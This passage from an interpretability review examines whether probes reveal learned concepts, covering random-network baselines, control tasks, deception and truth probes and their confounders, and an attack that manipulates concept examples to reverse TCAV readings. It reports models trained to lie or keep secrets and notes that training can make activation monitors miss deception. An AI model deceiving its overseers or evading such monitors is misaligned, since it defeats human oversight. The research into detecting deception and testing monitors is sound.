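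Non-identifiability may also matter less for steering than for saliency maps. Someone who wants an honest model can use any vector that makes it honest, even if many others would work. But two saliency maps that contradict each other leave the user without an explanation.

This argument is strong when the goal is to control a model, but weaker for claims about how the model represents honesty. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the three directions are the same. Zou and colleagues say that reading a concept from activations shows only a correlation, and that a direction that works well for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. Most of their experiments test prediction and the effect of adding a direction, so there is less evidence about the effects of removing a direction or restoring it afterward.

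A forum post, *SAE vs. RepE*, defends SAEs in a similar way, arguing that researchers can change a model's behaviour by fixing the values of its features. A commenter pointed out that when Anthropic researchers replaced features for Texas with features for China in an experiment, they multiplied the Texas features by −2, although setting them to zero should have been enough to remove Texas. The commenter concluded that the features hadn't cleanly separated the concepts. An intervention can therefore succeed even when the description of what it changes is inaccurate.

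### Top-down methods and engineering tests

Dan Hendrycks, another co-author of *Representation Engineering*, drew a different lesson from saliency maps. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that AI models are too complex to explain neuron by neuron, and that researchers should study high-level representations instead. They list saliency maps and SAEs among the field's disappointments. They write that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of a model, and show guided backpropagation as an example.

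That is accurate for guided backpropagation but not for saliency maps in general, since plain gradient maps did change. The history also doesn't favour representation engineering as clearly as Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. Saliency maps don't describe neurons or circuits, and they are mathematically closer to steering vectors than to SAEs. The article supports representation engineering with a list of applications, such as making models more honest and removing dangerous knowledge, but reports no comparison with random models or directions.

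Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 test of saliency maps on planted trojans, would judge every tool by whether it helps engineers. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper reviewed ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. Anthropic's paper fulfilled three, including demonstrations of safety-relevant features, but did not competitively find and remove a harmful behaviour. Casper thought SAE research worthwhile but objected to its reliance on hand-picked examples. For steering, Casper wanted researchers to choose the edits in advance and compare SAEs with other ways of making those edits.

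Researchers have since compared these tools with simpler methods. Such comparisons can show whether a tool is useful, but they don't establish what its directions mean. A steering vector could outperform simpler methods even if a very different vector worked just as well. A probe might also correctly identify a concept that the model uses, yet be less useful than asking the model directly.

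## Can a concept probe succeed on a network that has learned nothing?

As predicted, a concept probe can score well above chance on a network with random weights, because the activations still carry much of the input's information. The probe's result is correct, unlike a guided-backpropagation map that doesn't change when the weights are randomized, because the concept is readable from the activations. But the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that training produced the representation.

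### Why a probe can read a random network

Suppose a language model gives every word a random vector and represents a film review by the average of its word vectors. Let "great" have the vector (2, 1) and "dull" the vector (1, −1). A probe with the direction (0, 1) then scores "great" as 1 and "dull" as −1. A review that consists of "great" twice and "dull" once has the average vector (5/3, 1/3) and a positive score of 1/3. The probe learned which word is positive from the labels, because the random vectors contain no information about what the words mean. The network only had to give the two words different vectors.

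A probe with direction w gives a word with vector e the score w·e. If there are no more words than dimensions, random word vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any list of word scores, some w produces it. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, far fewer than the number of words in English, but sorting reviews may take only a few hundred informative words. Random layers don't erase this information, because the original word vector remains part of the residual stream.

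### The first comparisons with untrained encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, studied encoders that turn a sentence into a single vector. They built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. One of their encoders was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. They compared a version with random weights to versions trained on various tasks, including translation from English to French. A small nonlinear probe reached these accuracies:

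| What the probe predicts | Most common answer (%) | Average of word vectors (%) | Untrained encoder (%) | Encoder trained to translate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether one word was replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
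| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

A probe for tense scores 89.5% on the trained encoder, but it does almost as well on the untrained encoder and on a simple average of the word vectors. The score is therefore not evidence that learning to translate taught the encoder about tense. Conneau and colleagues explain that in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the majority tense of the sentence, so a probe can rely on the other verbs. Training helped more with sentence structure, and it made individual words much harder to read from the encoder's output.

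The result for replaced words is harder to explain. Averaging the word vectors barely beats chance, so the words alone are not enough to detect a replacement, yet the untrained encoder reaches 73.3%. Conneau and colleagues suspect a bias in the architecture but do not identify it.

These encoders still used some learned information, because their inputs were fastText word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. Only the layers that combine the words had random weights.

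Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, set a harder test. They looked for a matrix B that makes the distances between word vectors match the distances between words in the sentence's syntax tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps from word i to word j in the tree

They found such a matrix for BERT and for ELMo, a 2018 language model built from bidirectional LSTMs, but not for their baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* nevertheless cites this study as evidence that probes recover a surprising amount from random encoders. Both can be right, because a baseline can do much worse than a trained model and still do far better than chance. In a related experiment from the same year, a probe identified each word's parent in the syntax tree correctly 89.7% of the time on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% of the time on an untrained LSTM.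 Training roughly halved the errors, but the probe reached most of its accuracy without it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

That experiment comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, and proposed a comparison with meaningless labels. For part-of-speech tagging, where the probe chooses among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb, the procedure is:

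1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often. "Cat" might become a verb and "ran" an adjective.
2. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

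The control gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed by recognising the word and recalling its label, so the control measures how well the probe can memorise words. If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new sentences.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones:

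selectivity = 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was only 4.5. This probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar, even though it is slightly higher than the linear probe's. With only 10 hidden units, the nonlinear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags but fell to 80.6% on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

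The larger probe's errors also suggest that it was doing some of the linguistic analysis itself. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them, which is harder for a linear probe.

Selectivity doesn't separate the model's contribution to accuracy from the probe's, because the probe can learn the patterns in real tags but has to memorise random tags one by one. A selectivity of 26 therefore doesn't mean that 26 points of accuracy come from grammar.

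Nor does high selectivity require training. Hewitt and Liang also applied the linear probe to an LSTM with random weights, which received ELMo's trained word vectors as input:

| Encoder | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the probe on the untrained network, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher, which suggests that it relies less on recognising words. The comparison with random tags therefore reveals an effect of training that accuracy barely shows. But the probe on the untrained network still has a selectivity of 20.6, much higher than the 4.5 of the nonlinear probe on trained ELMo. A researcher who tested only the untrained network would have found high accuracy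 and good selectivity.

The table also casts doubt on Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, because the same linear probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7% depending on the encoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based probe scored a surprising 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random tags thus depends on how easily the probe can recover words from the activations, as well as on its capacity to memorise.

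### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, approached the problem through mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let T be a word's tag and R its representation. For any function c, the data-processing inequality gives

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A network computes its activations from the input sentence, and processing can't add information, so the activations can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. A random network that gives every sentence different activations loses none of this information, so by this measure it ties with the best trained network. A powerful enough probe with enough data could then read any property of the sentence from either network. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists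 this limit on processing among the properties of information theory that conflict with intuitions about machine learning, where processing often makes information easier to use.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare R with a deliberately reduced version of itself. Their control function replaces each word's representation with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The gain from context is

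gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They can't calculate the true values, so they estimate the gain by taking the average loss of a probe that sees only the word and subtracting the average loss of a probe on R. Suppose "duck" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. A probe that sees only the word can't get its average loss below 1 bit. If a probe on R gets it down to 0.2 bits, the estimated gain is 0.8 bits. Each probe's loss may be higher than the best possible loss for its input, and the estimate is off by the difference between these two excesses. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, note that this error is small when both probes fit about equally well.

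The other reply, from Voita and Titov (2020) in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, is to measure effort instead of accuracy, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total covers both the probe and its remaining errors. If the 45 tags were equally likely, a random tag would take log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for each distinct word, so memorising 10,000 words would take about 55,000 bits. A grammatical pattern that covers thousands of words takes far fewer bits. A large probe can therefore reach high accuracy on random tags, but only with a long description. Voita and Titov tested the idea on Hewitt and Liang's data, with a two-layer probe whose selectivity was only 4.2, and found that their measure doesn't require the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

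Description length can also distinguish trained from untrained encoders when accuracy can't. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained LSTMs nearly matched trained ones at tagging when the probe had all its training data, but did clearly worse when it had less. A probe could already read the tags from the untrained encoders' activations, but training the encoders made the tags easier to learn.

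### Testing against a hundred random networks

Most of these comparisons use a single random encoder, so they don't show how much the result varies between sets of random weights. Méloux and colleagues use many random encoders in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They first took one BERT model with random weights and averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Several components of the activations correlated with the review's sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested should remove the first finding, but it doesn't affect the probe's accuracy, which comes from real information about the words.

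Their remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B random networks and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, if 12 random networks match the trained one, p is 13/101, or 0.13. If none does, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues applied this to three probing results. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and a trained BERT. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a large margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the 100 random networks. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always picks the most common tag.

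The third test concerned a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world, which is tested by training a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names. Méloux and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and randomised its transformer blocks but kept the trained word embeddings. They report effects as Z, the number of baseline standard deviations between a result and the baseline's average. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45), with Z around 100 against guessing. Random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers beat the random blocks with Z around 25.

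The claim therefore still holds, but much of the "map" is already in the word embeddings. The Z of 25 is strong evidence of a gain over random networks, but that gain could be small. If R² had a standard deviation of only 0.004 across random networks, a gain of 0.1 would produce a Z of 25.

The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because a test with 1,000 sentences can miss a modest improvement, and the later layers did show a clear upward trend relative to the random networks. Méloux and colleagues similarly say that the other layers may well contain part-of-speech tags, but no more readably than random layers do.

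The choice of random network also matters. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) uses two versions of multilingual BERT. One has only random parameters, which shows how well a probe can do with just the architecture and its own training. The other keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the rest. Probes for grammatical relations did about as well on this second version as on the embeddings alone.

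One of the null models Méloux and colleagues suggest, randomly rotating the activations, does not suit a linear probe. The probe can undo the rotation, so this comparison would make every probing result look worthless.

### Controls in 2026

Recent papers often include a control with shuffled labels. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question and five documents, then trained a linear probe to tell whether the documents answer the question, fail to answer it or contradict each other. The probe's accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332, almost exactly the 0.333 expected from guessing among three classes.

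Some papers shuffle labels more selectively. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so the control probes can use position too. The real probes still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

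The shuffling has to include retraining the probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) found that, in simulations with no real effect, resampling test items while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% when the labels were shuffled and the probe refitted. Uncertainty in an estimated baseline can also matter. When Braun included it in the calculation, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

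### What shuffled labels cannot rule out

The random BERT would pass a shuffled-label control too. Its probe predicts sentiment above chance when trained on the real labels, and would fall to chance on new sentences if trained on shuffled labels. Passing shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but not that training put it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, blurs this distinction when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" a property, which may also be true of a random network's representation.

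Each control removes something different:

| Control | What it keeps | What it can rule out as the full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across examples | The activations | Luck and overfitting |
| One random label per word | The activations and each word's identity | The probe's ability to memorise words |
| Random noise instead of activations | The real labels | A probe that needs no information about the text |
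| Fully random network | The text, labels and architecture | Information that survives without training |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | All of these and the trained word vectors | Information already in the word vectors |

*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (Bei, Chun and colleagues, 2026) probed BERT for whether words in *Pride and Prejudice* refer to time, space, causality or characters. The probe reached 94% accuracy, compared with 47% for a control probe that was given noise instead of BERT's activations. But each occurrence of a word got new noise, so the control probe had no information about which occurrences were of the same word. A random BERT would have kept that information, which could help a lot here because all 25 examples of causality came from seven different words, and "for" and "therefore" made up 17 of them.

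Huq and colleagues provide better evidence that recognising words isn't enough. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the question and documents scored 0.356, close to chance. This result makes it less likely that a random network would reach 0.91, but doesn't test this directly, because even random layers combine words in ways that a frequency count can't.

Training checkpoints make it easy to combine the two kinds of control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured selectivity for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, from step 1 to step 143,000. At step 1 the weights have barely moved from their random starting values, so the first measurement serves as a random-network baseline.

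Another option is to probe for a property that individual words don't reveal. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Probes on the trained networks reached at least 99.97%, while probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. Parity can't be computed by adding up a separate score for each symbol, so it should be harder to decode from a random network than sentiment is. A probe on a random network may still succeed for short sequences. With two bits, the parity is x₁ + x₂ − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which a linear probe can read from a layer that contains the right ReLU unit. A wide random layer is likely to contain units that can be combined to give the same result.

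## Does a probe find the concept the model uses, or something correlated with it?

A probe can do far better on a trained model than on any random network and still not measure what its user thinks it measures. It may detect something that merely accompanies the concept in the training examples, or it may accurately read a concept that the model doesn't use for its task. The second case is one of the two remaining predictions, and the other is that someone will be able to reverse a probe's reading without changing the model's output. Much of the recent evidence comes from probes for truth and deception, which researchers hope to use as lie detectors.

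### How a probe picks up a confounder

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is t, which is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is 3c, where c is 1 if the answer follows the instructions given to the model and −1 if it doesn't. If every true answer in the training data follows the instructions and every false one breaks them, the activations are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The direction (1, 0), which measures truth, then separates true answers from false ones perfectly, but so does (0, 1), which measures whether the answer follows instructions.

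A probe that uses the difference between the two means gets the direction (2, 6), which mostly measures obedience because the second entry, the one for obedience, is larger. If the model disobeys its instructions by giving a true answer, the activation is (1, −3). The probe's score is 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, so it classifies the answer as false. Held-out examples from the same source can't reveal this error.

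Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found an early case of this kind. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a topic not in their training data. When they negated these statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53 to 60%.

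They concluded that the probes had learned some feature correlated with truth in the training set. One candidate is how well the words fit together, which a "not" hardly changes. A probe that ignored the "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, which is a little under 20% of the time. The real probes did better, so this feature can't be the whole explanation.

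In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler responded to the negation problem with a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Probes of this type learn from both affirmative and negated statements, so "not" no longer correlates with falsehood. But that removes only one confounder, and Bürger later helped find several others.

### Truth probes and role-play

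In that later work, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers, half given in character and half given as an ordinary assistant. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant.

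They tested eight published probes and a chat-adapted version of one of them. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false answers above true ones scores 0.

At first, each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it. The prompt alone then gives the lie away, since only the characters lie. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against a suspected confounder:

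- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer has the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer has the right ones, "[11]".

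For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs include:

| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
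| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row shows the honesty direction of Zou and colleagues. It does well on the characters' answers, but in the compliance test it nearly always gives the higher score to the wrong sum in the right brackets. All but one of the published probes scored below 0.5 on that test, and the exception scored 0.00 on persona belief.

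The role-play result may depend on how lying is defined. A model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't lying, because the character believes what it says, and a probe that follows the character's beliefs would be correct under that definition. This ambiguity doesn't affect the compliance test, where the model isn't playing a character and the correct answer to 7 + 6 is 13.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true, false and negated statements, and on questions that the model was instructed always to answer wrongly. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because they chose the training data to break those links. The role-play score is better evidence, since the training data contained no role-play characters. But other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder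 tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also found that their probes' performance depended mostly on the choice of training examples. The pair of instructions they used to contrast honesty with deception accounted for 70.6% of the variance. They recommend a separate probe for each type of deception.

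### When a probe ranks lies above truths

It is tempting to read a score far below 0.5 as a sign that the model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the probe's training data can produce such a score instead. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either one. With rivals they are opposites, so for any probe

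AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival in the test. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the truth, so this probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt.

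Probes trained on ally conversations are a clear case of an explanation that isn't identifiable, because those conversations don't determine how a probe will score with rivals. Jayabahu trained two probes for Llama 3.1 8B on ally conversations with differently worded prompts, then tested both on conversations that used one of those prompts. Both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

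### Lies from training, and unusual text

Researchers train most deception probes on models prompted to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested deception probes on 13 models trained to keep a secret, such as one that assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers. For a probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. For their own "Did you lie?" probe, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

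The AUROCs fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75 for both probes. They therefore still tended to rank lies above honest answers, and part of the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the new models. The probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When the model got its secret about gender from a prompt instead of from training, the "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, but the other was already near chance.

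These results depend on knowing that the models were lying rather than repeating a trained response. Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. This selection favours detectors that read the reasoning, and a language model that read it reached 0.82.

A probe can also fail because the model's representation gets worse. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues added typos to true and false statements, negated them, reordered their words or translated them. They trained new probes on the changed text, so the probes didn't have to transfer from one kind of text to another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC on simple statements was at least 0.96 with the original wording, and it fell as the model assigned the wording lower probability. The model's own judgements of whether the statements were true worsened even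 faster. This suggests that the model represented the truth of the changed statements less well, in which case the drop in AUROC doesn't show a fault in the probes.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

The tests so far check for confounders that researchers already suspected. Braun uses a more general control for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a set of test questions during training. Such a probe separates the suspect questions from questions the model hasn't seen, but it may be detecting a difference in topic or style.

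Braun therefore trains a second classifier on surface differences. Its inputs are the average of the input word vectors, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the text's probability under an unrelated model. They include nothing computed by the later layers of the tested model. On WikiMIA, a dataset that contrasts older with newer Wikipedia text, this classifier was correct about 86% of the time, so a probe's success there is no evidence that the model remembers anything. On training and held-out text from the Pile, a large public corpus, the classifier scored 49 to 52%, close to chance, so that comparison was fair.

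The obvious next step is to subtract:

excess separability = probe accuracy − rival accuracy

But the difference depends on how many features the rival has. In simulations with no real difference to detect, a test based on the largest difference across layers gave false alarms 3% of the time when the rival had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With so many features and few examples, the rival's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better.

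Braun addresses this by comparing layers. If a probe's accuracy rises from 0.60 at an early layer to 0.80 at a late one, its excess over the rival rises by 0.20 whatever the rival scores, because the same score is subtracted at both layers. However, surface differences can be easier to read at some layers than at others, by as much as 29 percentage points on WikiMIA. Braun estimates this effect by splitting the unseen questions into two groups that differ on the surface, then subtracts it, but the estimate is noisy.

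The same control would be useful for truth probes. When each answer in the role-play data stays with its own prompt, a classifier given only the prompt can identify every lie, so a probe's AUROC of 0.94 is not evidence that it detects truth. Passing the control would be weaker evidence for a probe than failing it would be against one, because the comparison classifier uses only the features its designer thought of, and word counts may not capture whether an answer follows an instruction.

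### Readable but not used

A probe that reads exactly the right concept may still be reading something the model ignores. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them at all, a result that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, cite as a reason to test for use directly. Their own method removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model does:

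1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions it uses from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations on to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.

Removing many directions damages a model whatever they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They applied the method to the 768-dimensional last layer of BERT, which predicted the correct word about 94% of the time before any removal.

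| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

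Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from a model's representations, one at a time, and found no detectable relation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction. The probe identified the start of a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer, yet removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Parts of speech clearly mattered, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to 92.7% when the 45 part-of-speech tags were given back to the model as extra inputs and its output layer was retrained. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them left only 30 of the 768 dimensions.

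The phrase result supports the prediction that a probe can read a concept the model doesn't use, but only for the last layer. BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. It may also use phrase ends a little when guessing a hidden word, since removing them lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

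A quicker and more common test removes only the probe's own direction. If w has length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

*Refit the Probe* shows that a concept is usually still in the model after an attempt to remove it, so neither a large drop in the model's accuracy nor the lack of one establishes whether the model needs the concept.

The experiments used four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state as it processes its input. Each network learned to track one of three things: the parity of a sequence, the order of three objects as they are rearranged, or how deeply brackets are nested. A further check used bracket counts in Python code.

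After removing a probe's direction, the researcher trained a new probe on the same layer. For a transformer on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba on parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

This happens when a network stores the same information more than once. If the activation is (y, y) and the probe reads the first entry, removing that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. Whether the model's accuracy falls depends on which copy the later layers use. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by at most 4.9%, which would suggest that the networks hardly depended on the information.

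Repeating the removal, as Elazar and colleagues did, reversed that conclusion. On these two tasks, nine of ten combinations of task and design lost between 78 and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The exception, Mamba on parity, lost 46% on average. In one of its runs, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance but didn't change the network's accuracy, so this network didn't depend on the information at that layer even though a probe could read it.

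The large losses don't show that readable concepts are usually used. Each network's task was to output the same quantity the probe read, so it would be surprising if the network didn't need it. BERT, by contrast, was never trained to output phrase boundaries. The method also has limits in larger models. Pythia-160M lost 71% on parity and Mamba-130M lost 89%, but only 4 of 16 runs across the pretrained models reached the point where no linear probe beat chance. A concept may also survive in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can detect.

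These results weaken one of the four kinds of evidence Zou and colleagues proposed, which is that removing a direction should impair the behaviour. If it does, something downstream relied on that direction, but unchanged behaviour shows little until a newly trained probe also fails to find the concept.

### Changing a concept vector without changing the model

A concept vector also depends on examples that have nothing to do with the concept. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common kind of vector, the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the non-concept examples. Users choose the concept examples with care, but the paper calls the choice of non-concept examples, which can be random photographs or pure noise, "rather arbitrary". Suppose the concept examples have a mean activation of (2, 1). If the non-concept examples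 average (0, 0), the vector is (2, 1). If they average (3, 0), it is (−1, 1). When the gradient of a class score is (1, 0) for every image, TCAV's sensitivity is 2 with the first vector and −1 with the second. The TCAV score, the share of images with a positive sensitivity, therefore drops from 1 to 0, although the model and its predictions stay the same.

Collecting more examples doesn't solve this. Schnoor and colleagues show that the random variation in v is

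Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of non-concept and concept examples, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ measure how much their activations vary. The variation shrinks as the numbers grow, but v then settles on the difference for whichever non-concept examples the user picked. To illustrate the danger, they altered the concept vector in an image classifier so as to push the sensitivity scores of three classes towards signs they had chosen. This was a deliberate worst case, and it doesn't show how much an ordinary change of photographs would matter.

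An earlier experiment suggests that ordinary changes to the non-concept examples may matter less. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) computed each TCAV result with 70 different sets of 50 random photographs as these examples, and its conclusions held across the sets. But all 70 sets came from ImageNet, so they had similar averages.

Brown and Kvinge instead attacked the concept examples. They altered only 40 pictures of stripes, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and TCAV no longer identified stripes as important to the class "zebra". With altered pictures of corgis, it identified corgis as important to the class "honeycomb". The effect varied with the class and the layer. Pictures altered for one network also distorted TCAV's results on two others with different designs, so an attacker wouldn't need access to the network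 under study.

The attack changed neither the classifier nor the zebra photographs, so it confirms the prediction that someone can reverse a reading without changing the output. The attacker must control the examples that define the concept, so keeping those examples secure protects a user from this attack. Work cited by Jayabahu indicates that training can also make activation monitors miss what they were built to detect, and securing the examples would not prevent that.

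## Does a steering effect depend on the chosen direction?

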